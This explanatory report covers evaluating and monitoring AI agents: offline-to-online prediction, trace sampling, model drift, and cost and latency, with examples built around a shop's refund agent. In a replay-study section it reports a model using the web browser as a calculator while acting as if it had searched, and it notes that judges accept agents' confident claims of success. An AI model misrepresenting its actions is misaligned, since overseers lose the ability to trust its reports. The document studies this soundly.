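Gupta and colleagues report a close relationship between offline and online results for an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. For 11 versions of the agent, they compared the average failure rate on model-judged checks with a survey score based on whether customers would recommend the service. Two versions that cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 points also raised the survey score by about 37 points. A version with little offline improvement barely changed the survey score.

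This is the most relevant result for the shop, because the agent does similar work and the outcome is customers' own opinion. However, the versions differed greatly. The original could only search a set of help articles or transfer the customer to staff, while later versions could track a delivery and order a new card, so it is unsurprising that customers preferred them. The team also used the offline scores to discard unpromising versions, so the comparison leaves out most cases in which a low offline score might have been wrong. With 11 versions this different, the study gives little information about gains of one or two points.

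Nubank's other agents show how much the relationship between offline and online gains can vary between products. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debt, the best version reduced failures on the offline checks by only 3.5 points but raised the survey score by 40. For an agent that explains credit limits, failures fell by 15 points on one check and 11 on another, but the survey score rose by only 4.5. The agents had different checks, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio of offline to online gains, but a team that used the first agent's ratio to predict the second's survey gain would have greatly overestimated it.

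*LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising (2026)*, a smaller study, also found that offline and online results moved in the same direction. It compared successive versions of two systems that choose which products to advertise, and the versions that a language model rated as more relevant did better on clicks and purchases. The relationship was weaker for the system that relied on users' past engagement. The study covered only two new versions of each system, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence, especially if most of the changes were improvements.

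### Replaying past conversations

An offline gain can fail to appear online because the product behaves differently in live use, or because it behaves as expected but doesn't help users. OpenAI's replay method, in which a new model answers the last message of past conversations, tests only for differences in behavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used the same graders before and after release to check whether replay had predicted how often the model would misbehave.

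For kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts covering the same categories. This strongly supports drawing offline tasks from ordinary traffic as well as from the worst failures.

For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These were eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

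The worst forecast was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and live environments. If the two had matched exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is another reason to test the shop's agent in the harness that customers use.

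### What a team with few past experiments can conclude

The size of the difference between versions explains only part of the disagreement among these studies. Offline scores predicted online results well at Nubank, where the versions differed greatly, and poorly when a judge assessed pairs of headlines or web pages. But Meta's classifier did worst when the versions differed in capability tier. In the two later batches, it predicted the wrong direction in 53 of 54 comparisons between tiers, and the combined predictor corrected these errors largely because it also used the tier as an input. A close match between the score and the outcome probably helps, since the Upworthy judge rated something other than clicks, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions, since Meta's classifier was trained on users' behaviour. No study varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed, so it is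 unclear which matters more.

Few teams could learn Schultzberg's rule from their own past experiments. In his example, a team would need about 30 past changes for an 80% chance of detecting any relationship between offline and online gains, and far more to set a reliable threshold. Each change would also need a large A/B test. If the agent resolves 70% of requests, measuring the difference between groups with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points requires about 47,000 customers per group. With 2,000 per group, the true squared correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.02, and the team would need around 400 experiments to distinguish that from zero.

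Such a team can still use offline gains to decide which changes to A/B test. Spotify recommends running offline tests before experiments, not in place of them. In its account of a conference in late 2026, it adds that AI currently looks more promising for making experiments efficient than for replacing them. Spotify sells experimentation software, so it has an interest in this view, but Meta's researchers reached much the same conclusion about their own predictor.

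Some offline results are useful even without evidence that offline gains predict online gains. If a new version pays a refund twice in a test that copies the live payment system, the shop should block that version whatever its overall score. A large gain on a common customer request, such as two refunds in one message, is also a good reason to expect a benefit.

A gain of one or two points on a model-judged suite is much weaker evidence. Even in Schultzberg's favourable example, a change with a gain that small has a 19% to 33% chance of not helping. A shop with too few customers for an A/B test might reasonably accept that risk for a wording change it can undo in minutes, but not for a change to how the agent approves payments.

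The shop can also start a log now, recording each change's type, offline gain, online result and both margins of error. It should run A/B tests on a few randomly chosen changes with poor offline scores too. Schultzberg shows that the correction for noise can be badly wrong if the log contains only changes that passed an offline check. In one of his examples, the correction turns a true squared correlation of 0.6 into 1.

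## Monitoring the quality of live answers

After release, the refund agent handles requests for which nobody has prepared a correct answer. According to Anthropic's guide, production monitoring shows how agents actually perform but "lacks ground truth for grading".

Sometimes a team learns only later whether an answer was right. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps doctors obtain insurance approval for treatments. Its developers learn of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. The shop might similarly discover a double refund when it checks its accounts at the end of the month. Until then, it has to rely on indirect signs.

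### From one trace to a new offline test

Suppose a customer's kettle arrived on 2 March and broke, and the shop sent a replacement that arrived on 27 March. On 10 April the customer writes that the replacement has broken too. Under the shop's policy, the 30 days run from the replacement's delivery, so the customer is on day 14. The agent looks up the order, counts from the original delivery, gets 39 days and politely refuses. The customer writes "OK, thanks" and leaves.

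The harness saves a trace of the conversation, along with the versions of the model, instructions and harness. The trace includes both delivery dates, so a careful reader can spot the mistake.

Anthropic recommends reading a sample of traces every week. Suppose this one is in the shop's random sample. The staff member who reads it notices the wrong date, and a developer writes a check that flags every refusal for lateness if any parcel on the order arrived within the previous 30 days. When the developer runs it on last month's traces, it flags 11 refusals. Staff read them and find eight were wrong. In the other three, the recent parcel contained a different item.

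The check can now run on every conversation and alert the team when it flags too many, but the threshold is hard to choose. Suppose another check, for customers who ask twice to speak to a person, flags an average of four conversations a day. If the daily count varies randomly, it will reach ten or more on about 0.8% of normal days, so an alert at ten gives a false alarm roughly every four months. With 20 such checks, the team would get about one false alarm a week. But if the true rate doubled to eight a day, the alert would go off on only 28% of days, so the team would take three or four days on average to notice.

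Finally, the team turns the conversation into an offline task with both deliveries in the database and a $40 refund as the correct result. It also adds a version in which the replacement arrived 31 days ago and the agent should refuse the refund.

### How each signal is biased

Most of the usual signals would have missed this mistake. The customer left no rating and didn't write again. A check for refunds that break the rules would not have flagged it, because no refund was issued. A model judge given only the messages would have found a correct explanation of the 30-day limit.

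| Signal | What it can reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and complaints | Problems the team did not expect | Few users respond, and those who do may differ from the rest |
| Retries and repeat contacts | Requests that the agent probably did not resolve | Misses people who give up; includes people with a new question |
| Edits to the agent's drafts | Text that the user found wrong or unsuitable | Misses errors the user overlooked; includes changes of taste |
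| Hand-offs to a person | Requests the agent could not finish | Includes correct transfers; can fall because staff are harder to reach |
| Rule checks | Breaches of known rules, in every conversation | Misses anything for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Model judge without a reference answer | Unclear, rude or unsupported replies, in large numbers | Often accepts a confident claim of success |
| Human reading | New and subtle failures | Covers few conversations; readers get tired and disagree |

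According to Anthropic, user feedback is sparse, comes from a self-selected group and skews towards severe problems. This can make ratings misleading. Suppose a shop's AI agent serves 10,000 customers and 8,000 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied customers leave a thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a thumbs-down, the shop receives 160 positive ratings and 200 negative ones. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of customers are satisfied. If the shop then makes the rating button more prominent and twice as many satisfied customers use it, the positive share rises to 62% even though the agent has not improved.

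The bias would matter less if it stayed constant, because the shop could still follow the trend. But the bias can shift when a new button, a new group of customers or a chattier agent changes who responds.

Behavioural data covers more people than ratings do, but it is ambiguous. A transfer to staff is a failure if the agent couldn't read a delivery date, but correct if the refund is above $100. Repeat contacts also arrive too late to reveal a fault on the day it appears.

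Rule checks and model judges have much the same strengths and weaknesses in production as in offline tests. Code can compare every refund with the delivery date, the $100 limit and the record of the customer's consent. A model judge should receive the tool results and the policy as well as the messages, or it can't detect that the agent used the wrong date.

Rare failures also make a judge's flags less reliable. If 1% of live conversations fail, and a judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good conversations, about 85% of its flags will be wrong. The judge can still save staff a lot of reading, but the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of failures.

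### How many conversations to read

If a failure occurs independently in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

| Frequency of the failure | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

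A shop with 500 refund requests a week would need to read every conversation for six weeks, about 3,000 in all, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. At three minutes each, that would take about 150 hours. Readers also miss some failures, and if they notice only 80%, the shop would need to read about 3,700 conversations.

Finding a failure is much easier than measuring how often it happens. If the staff find three cases in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, and they would have little chance of noticing if it doubled. If they find none, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but the failure could still affect a customer every two weeks.

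The sample should be random and spread over time. A reviewer who takes the first 50 conversations every Monday morning will miss a fault that affects only Saturday's customers. Failures also come in clusters, for instance when a delivery company sends wrong dates for one afternoon, which makes the formula too optimistic.

### Targeted sampling

Staff can find more failures per hour by reading conversations that already look suspicious, such as those with a thumbs-down, a very large refund or a low score from a model judge. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combined this with random checks. All those that used a model judge also used human review. The judge rated its confidence in each answer, and the team sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the others.

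A targeted sample can't be used directly to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 conversations. Staff read a random 200 of the flagged conversations and a random 200 of the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 2% |

Among the conversations that staff read, 16% failed (64 of 400). But flagged conversations make up half of the sample and only 5% of the traffic. The team has to weight each group by its true size:

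overall failure rate = 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

By this estimate, there are 340 failures, 190 of them in conversations the judge did not flag. A team that read only flagged conversations would miss more than half of the failures and would not learn what kinds the judge overlooks. The estimate is rough, because four failures in 200 unflagged conversations are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.5% to 5% in that group, which puts the overall rate between about 2% and 6%.

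Trends in a targeted sample are misleading for the same reason. If the developers improve the judge so that a larger share of its flags are correct, the failure rate among flagged conversations goes up even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Changes in the requests, the product or the model

Suppose the agent resolves 80% of ordinary requests without staff but only 40% of those about lost parcels. If lost parcels make up 10% of requests, it resolves 76% overall. If their share rises to 30% during a postal strike, the overall figure drops to 68%, even though the agent handles each type of request as well as before. Reporting each type separately would show this, provided the shop already has a category for lost parcels.

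A similar drop could come from changes in the product, such as to its instructions or tools. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) describes a panel of practitioners discussing drift in embeddings, the lists of numbers that search software uses to compare texts by meaning. If the shop updates the software that produces these numbers but keeps the old ones for its policy manual, the search may return the wrong section without reporting an error.

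The model itself can also change. Most teams use a model hosted by another company, which can modify the model or how it runs without telling them.

To separate these causes, the shop can run the same tests against the live service every day. It could run 40 tasks from its offline suite five times each through the current product, under the same conditions as its offline tests. It should also send a fixed set of prompts directly to the model, with instructions and settings that never change.

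| Live quality | Fixed tasks through the product | Fixed prompts straight to the model | Most likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Users' requests, or live data that the tests do not use |
| Falls | Fall | Steady | The instructions, harness or tools |
| Falls | Fall | Fall | The model, or the way its host runs it |

The table is a guide to where to look, but the fixed tests may not cover the requests that got worse. Two things can change in the same week, so the shop also needs a dated log of its own releases. Scores also vary by chance. If each trial has a 90% chance of success and there are 200 trials a day, the standard error of the daily score is about 2 points, so a 3-point drop on a single day is weak evidence of a real decline. Averaging over a week reduces the standard error to 0.8 points, but the team then notices changes later.

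Cheaper tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether it got worse. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests for more than four months to 189 live endpoints, each of which is one model as offered by one provider. They asked for a single token each time and recorded its log probability, a measure of how likely the model was to produce it. A lasting shift in this number suggests that the model or the software running it has changed. They estimated that the method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

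They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one for every 20 months of monitoring an endpoint, if they tracked all the endpoints throughout. The changes remain unconfirmed. The providers Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. This doesn't show that closed models are more stable, because the method needs log probabilities, which many providers don't return.

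*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects changes in a model from its output alone. It works because, when the randomness setting is low, even a tiny change in the model can greatly alter which outputs it produces. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. A shop could use such a test to trigger its full set of refund tasks whenever the model appears to have changed.

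### The same model at different hosts

Moving to a cheaper host also changes the product, even if the model keeps its name. One reason is that the host may compress the model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster and uses less memory.

*Token Arena* compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, six of which used a more heavily compressed version. Those six scored an average of 5.5 points lower than the other 13 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 9 points lower on the harder AIME 2025. There was no gap on simple general-knowledge questions. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a single service's score is noisy, but averages over several services are better evidence. The providers had labelled these versions as compressed or "Turbo", so a team that read the label would have had some warning.

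It is unclear how much of this applies to refunds, which involve little mathematics. But the result is a good reason to include difficult tasks in the daily tests, such as an order with three deliveries and a partial refund. If every fixed task is easy, the shop could switch to a worse version of the model and see no change in the score.

Hosts also differ in ways that can break a product without changing how well the model reasons. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests from the last quarter of 2025 and found that hosts differed in how long a conversation they accept, which request formats they support and how they report errors. Some failures came with the wrong error code or an empty error message, so if the shop counts failures by error code, it could record a failed request as a success.

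Li and colleagues did not establish whether answers from different hosts were equally good. They also work on AI Ping, the service that supplied the data, and its traffic may not resemble the wider market's. Their study supports testing a new host for compatibility before switching, but it doesn't show how often switching makes answers worse.

### Surveys of how teams evaluate

Human review is still common in live products. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question on evaluation methods, 74% used human checks, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 39% combined a model judge with human review.

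The paper's abstract says the 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey question allowed several answers, so it can't show which method they relied on most. With 31 respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and events linked to their university. The figures usefully describe some experienced teams, but they are not an estimate for the industry.

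The same study reports that 15 of the 20 teams interviewed (75%) worked without a benchmark set and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring. In many of these products, an expert approves each action the agent suggests. The refund agent needs no such approval below $100, so the shop needs an offline suite and automatic monitoring more than those teams did.

Other surveys suggest that many companies know little about the quality of their agents' live answers. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of 157 enterprises ran real-time quality checks on live traffic. Pogorelec's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of IT professionals could not measure the quality of their agents' output.

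VentureBeat also asked whether companies let agents change live systems based on automated evaluation alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed certain changes without human review, and another 24% were preparing to within a year. Together they made up 56% of respondents, compared with 75% in July.

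The two waves used the same measure but surveyed different people. VentureBeat surveyed 108 enterprises in July, according to the website Renascence, and 140 respondents in August. Both groups were self-selected. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group, but this doesn't explain the 19-point fall, because the share fell even more among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error on the 19-point fall is about 12 or 13 points.

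However, the groups may have differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, and it seems unlikely that so many companies adopted them that quickly. The survey did not follow the same organisations from July to August, although Plumb calls the fall in trust a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations. It is probably safer to treat the fall as a hint of growing caution until later waves confirm it.

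VentureBeat's June figure of 66% is inconclusive. It is apparently a share of all respondents, including those without autonomous agents, so it can't be compared directly with the 75% from July. The August figure on the same basis is 47%, which also points to a decline.

In an August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that, within the past year, an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. The survey did not cover how many features passed the tests and worked, so the 61% is not a failure rate for tested products.

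### Privacy and missing standards

A refund conversation can contain a name, an address and payment details, and customers may add information the shop never asked for. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. A 2026 paper for NIST by Rao and colleagues identifies privacy as a barrier to monitoring. Removing names is not always enough, because the time of a conversation and the agent's actions can identify a customer. Contracts with business customers can also prevent a company from sharing logs with outside reviewers.

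Privacy measures can make the sample less representative, for example if the shop excludes customers who refuse to let staff read their conversations. They can also hide mistakes. If the shop's software had removed all dates from the kettle conversation, the reader could not have noticed that the agent counted from the wrong delivery. Replacing each date with the number of days since the customer's first order would protect the customer better than keeping the dates and still reveal the mistake. Some checks don't require anyone to read the conversation, such as code that compares refunds with delivery dates inside the shop's systems.

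Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how it interacts with people, security, compliance with the law and large-scale effects on society. Workshop participants complained of a lack of standards, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Interaction with people made up a larger share of the participants' comments than of the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected it. The paper collects expert opinions and doesn't test which monitoring methods work, so a team can use the six areas as a checklist but still has to choose its own measures.

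### From a pattern to a cause

With good monitoring, the shop can learn what its agent does and roughly how often. Suppose the traces show that customers receive a refund in 45% of the conversations in which the agent asks for a photograph and in 70% of the others. The request may put honest customers off, but the agent may also ask for photographs mainly when a claim is doubtful, in which case the shop would expect fewer refunds. Reading more traces would help the staff judge which explanation is more likely, but the two groups of customers would still differ.

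To find the cause, the shop has to change something and compare the results. For example, it could have the agent ask only a randomly chosen group of customers for a photograph. For a single failure such as the refused kettle, a developer can rerun the recorded request several times each with the old and new instructions, keeping everything else the same.

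## Measuring cost and latency before and after release

The shop's traces also record when each call to the model began and ended, and how many tokens it used. The shop can use these records to calculate how long customers wait and how much it costs to process each refund. Both can increase even when the answers stay as good as before. Offline tests give an estimate before release, but some of the largest costs and delays occur only with real customers.

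### Waiting times

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Output speed is the number of tokens that arrive per second, and total time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token. If output speed covers only the period after the first token, then:

total time ≈ time to first token + output tokens / output speed

A reply of 300 tokens that starts after 2 seconds and arrives at 50 tokens a second takes 8 seconds.

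Testers define output speed in different ways. Li and colleagues, who compared hosts of the same open models, measure it from the first token, which gives 50 tokens a second in this example. Since 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis has divided output tokens by the whole request time, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. That method gives 37.5 tokens a second. A team that compares speeds from two testers, or from Artificial Analysis before and after that date, could mistake a difference in definition for a difference in the service.

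Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so their first token may belong to reasoning that the customer never sees. Artificial Analysis therefore also measures the time to the first token of the answer. That isn't quite enough for the refund agent, which may look up the order and the policy before it writes to the customer. The shop should measure the time from the customer's message to the first visible word, including every call in between.

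### How an average hides the slowest requests

Suppose ten requests take 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 26 seconds. The average is 5 seconds, although nine of the ten took 4 seconds or less. A version that took 5 seconds every time would have the same average.

A latency percentile is the time within which a given percentage of requests finish. In this example, the 50th percentile, or median, is 3 seconds and the 90th is 4 seconds, so neither reflects the one customer's 26-second wait. Teams therefore also track tail latency, usually the 95th or 99th percentile.

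Estimating high percentiles takes a lot of data. Out of 1,000 requests, about ten should be slower than the true 99th percentile, but chance could easily make it four or 16. The true value could therefore lie anywhere between about the 4th and the 17th slowest request, and 50 offline tasks give almost no information about it. A team also needs to keep the individual times instead of averaging percentiles from different hours, because an average would count a quiet hour with ten requests as much as a busy one with 1,000.

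### Delays in a chain of calls

An agent makes many calls for one task, so rare delays affect a lot of tasks. If a task needs 20 calls in sequence and each has a 1% chance of being slow, the task has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one slow call. If a normal call takes 2 seconds and a slow one takes 20, a task with no slow calls takes 40 seconds and a task with one takes 58 seconds.

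*The Tail at Scale*, an article about Google's services, describes the same problem for calls made in parallel. If a request has to wait for 100 servers and each is slow 1% of the time, 63% of requests are slow. Parallel delays overlap instead of adding up as they do in sequence. Both calculations assume that slow calls occur independently. If they come in bursts, for instance because the model's host is congested, fewer than 18% of tasks will include a slow call, but some of those will include several.

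One of Google's remedies is to send a second copy of a request when the first takes unusually long, and to use whichever answer arrives first. In a test that read 1,000 stored values, this cut the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds and added only 2% more requests. The shop could do the same for looking up orders, but it should never do it for refunds, because the customer might be refunded twice.

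### What a task costs

Providers usually charge different prices for new input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the provider has kept from a recent request and can reuse cheaply. The cost of a task is the sum over all its calls, plus any fees for tools such as a paid search service:

cost of a task = sum over calls of (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) + tool fees

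In an example from Epoch AI, a single call to Claude Opus 5 uses 100,000 cached input tokens at $0.50 per million, 1,000 new input tokens at $6.25 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $25 per million, for a total of about $0.08. The price for new tokens includes caching them for five minutes. If the cache had expired and all 101,000 input tokens were charged as new, the call would cost about $0.66, eight times as much.

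Long tasks are expensive because the harness normally resends the whole conversation with each call. If the refund agent's instructions take 6,000 tokens and each call adds 500, 10 calls send 82,500 input tokens in total and 20 calls send 215,000. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that input tokens drive the cost of coding agents, and *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) concludes that cutting the number of turns saves much more than shortening the prompt.

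Shortening the input can even raise the total cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens from tools' output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and rereading it. The shop should therefore judge such savings by the cost of the whole task.

### Cost per successful task

A product with a low cost per attempt can still be expensive to use if it often fails. Cost per successful task accounts for these failures by dividing total spending by the number of tasks completed correctly. This equals the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

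| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.14 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per successful task | $0.167 | $0.156 |
| Cost per task if staff repair each failure for $5 | $2.10 | $0.64 |

Version B costs 40% more per attempt but slightly less per success. The last row adds the cost of repairs. Version A costs $0.10 plus 40% of $5, and version B costs $0.14 plus 10% of $5. The model's price has little effect on these totals, and B is cheaper per task whenever a failure costs the shop more than about 13 cents.

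The comparison without repairs also needs more evidence. If each success rate came from 50 tasks, version A's cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from $0.14 to $0.22, so version B's one-cent advantage could be due to chance. With repairs included, the plausible ranges are about $1.42 to $2.78 for A and $0.23 to $1.06 for B, which don't overlap.

These figures leave out failures that nobody notices. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop spends nothing on fixing the mistake but may lose the customer.

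### What offline tests measure well

An offline suite works well for comparing the tokens, steps and cost of two versions, because both get identical tasks. Anthropic's sample set-up for a refund agent records the number of turns, tool calls and tokens, along with three measures of speed, and limits each conversation to ten turns. The shop should store token counts separately from dollar cost so that it can recalculate the cost when prices change.

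The cost of the same task can vary widely between runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the most expensive runs of a problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) repeated 48 tasks at least eight times each with GPT-5.4 and also found wide variation. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the typical spread was a factor of 1.34, and this spread grew almost in proportion to the average cost.

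Suppose the cost of a task varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30%. If the shop runs both versions once on each of 50 tasks, the average cost difference has a margin of error of about ±12%, so a saving of 10% would be hard to detect. Running each task five times would reduce the margin to about ±5%, assuming the change affects all tasks in similar proportion.

Offline tests are much less reliable for latency than for cost. Teams usually run many tasks at once to save time, so the tasks slow one another down and hit the provider's rate limits. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) leaves latency out of its results for this reason.

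### What only live traffic reveals

At busy times, requests queue. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average total time is:

average time = working time / (1 − share of the time the server is busy)

On a server that handles one request at a time, a 2-second job takes 4 seconds on average when the server is busy half the time, 20 seconds at 90% and 40 seconds at 95%. Model servers handle many requests together, so the real figures will differ, but waits still tend to rise steeply as the servers approach their limit. An offline suite that runs at night may miss these delays because the servers may be less busy then.

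Caching also saves more money in tests than in production, because a simulated customer replies within seconds, before the stored text expires. A real customer may spend ten minutes looking for an order number, by which time a five-minute cache has expired and the next call costs far more.

Real conversations can also be longer than test tasks, and a model that is faster on short inputs may be slower on long ones. Epoch AI estimates that with 50,000 tokens of input, GPT-6 Sol produced its first token after 1.32 seconds, compared with 2.34 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol. With 850,000 tokens, GPT-6 Sol took 17.43 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol took 15.14. Long inputs can also raise the price per token. OpenAI doubles its input price and charges 1.5 times as much for output when a request to a GPT-5.6 model exceeds 272,000 input tokens. This hardly matters for refunds, but it could matter for a coding assistant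 that reads large projects.

Retries after errors in production add calls that the offline tests may not need. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that failed attempts at coding tasks cost more than successful ones, partly because agents get stuck in loops.

Cost also depends on the mix of users. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, compared coding tasks of equal difficulty and found that token use varied greatly with the programming language. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile. A coding assistant's average cost could therefore rise because a new customer uses a rare language, even if the product hasn't changed.

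### Load testing

A load test simulates many users at once, so the team can find queues before its customers do. The shop first needs to estimate how many conversations will be open at the same time:

conversations open at once = new conversations per minute × average length in minutes

If the shop expects 120 refund requests an hour during a sale, and each conversation lasts ten minutes, about 20 will be open at once. It can start the test with 20 open conversations, then try 40 and 80 to see where waits or errors start to climb. At $0.14 a conversation, half an hour at the expected load would cost under $10. The test should use the simulated payment system and the shop's own order database, because the database may slow down before the model does.

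Artificial Analysis uses a similar method to test hardware. It doubles the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 64, then adds 64 at a time until total output per second stops growing. Every request has 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. These fixed lengths make systems easy to compare, but the test bears little resemblance to an agent's work.

AgentX, described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, is closer to real use because it replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including their growing inputs and the pauses between turns. It puts a unique marker at the start of each replayed conversation so that the server can't reuse text from an earlier replay and look faster than it would in practice. It also checks whether the computer sending the requests has become the bottleneck.

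AgentX keeps the number of active sessions constant, and each session waits for an answer before it continues. A slow server therefore receives fewer requests. During a sale, new customers keep arriving however slow the agent is, so the shop should also run a test that starts conversations at a fixed rate.

### CursorBench scores and costs by effort level

Many models let the user choose how much effort the model spends on a task, and more effort usually means more reasoning, higher cost and a longer wait. The CursorBench 4.1 leaderboard, as Cursor published it on 1 December 2026, lists 53 combinations of model and effort level. These are the scores and average costs per task for four of the 12 models.

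| Effort | Gemini 4 Neon | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45.5%, $1.26 | 53.4%, $4.26 | 42.7%, $1.43 | 27.8%, $0.08 |
| Medium | 57.7%, $3.07 | 54.2%, $5.01 | 50.0%, $2.85 | 34.2%, $0.17 |
| High | 63.7%, $6.54 | 56.5%, $10.51 | 54.5%, $3.87 | 37.5%, $0.31 |
| Extra high | 65.4%, $10.67 | 58.8%, $17.84 | 56.7%, $6.54 | 45.2%, $0.56 |
| Max | not listed | 61.3%, $48.11 | 58.1%, $11.88 | 48.4%, $1.14 |

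All 12 models score higher at each step up in effort, but the last few points are expensive. If the score is roughly a success rate, moving Gemini 4 Neon from medium to high effort costs about $58 per extra success, and moving from high to extra high costs about $243. For Fable 5.2, the step from extra high to max costs about $1,200 per extra success. A step is worthwhile only if a failure costs the team more than the step costs per extra success. Some of the smaller gains may be noise.

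For 44 of the 53 combinations, a cheaper one scores at least as well. Haiku 5.5 at max effort gets 48.4% for $1.14, while Grok 4.7 at extra high gets 48.6% for $10.19. But Haiku uses nearly four times as many tokens and about 50% more steps, so it may well take longer. Higher effort can be slow. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Claude Code with Opus 4.8 averaged 8.8 minutes per task at medium reasoning and 17.7 at the maximum.

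Lower effort doesn't always save money. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $8.64 per task at low effort and $7.22 at medium, even though it uses less than half as many tokens at low effort. The extra cost probably comes from repeated input, because the model takes 127 steps at low effort and 83 at medium.

Cursor calculates these costs from published prices and the tokens used, including cache reads and writes. It has revised several models' costs after price changes, so a team using the leaderboard months later should check current prices. The costs also come from runs in Cursor's own harness, and they may differ in another. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model.

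### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that agent evaluations must control for cost, because an agent can otherwise rank higher on a leaderboard just by spending more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University, put this into practice. For the 2025 HAL paper, Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000 in total.

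The most expensive model was among the best for its cost on only one of nine benchmarks. On a web browsing test, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and another cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. Higher reasoning effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

That last result conflicts with CursorBench 4.1, where every increase in effort raised the score. The models in the HAL study are older, and the Anthropic models' "high" setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The tasks differ too, so a team can't assume that either pattern will hold for its own product.

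HAL's costs need more caution. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated them from the published logs and found that the software had counted some calls twice. Reported token use was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, HAL listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but had not recalculated the costs by 3 November 2026.

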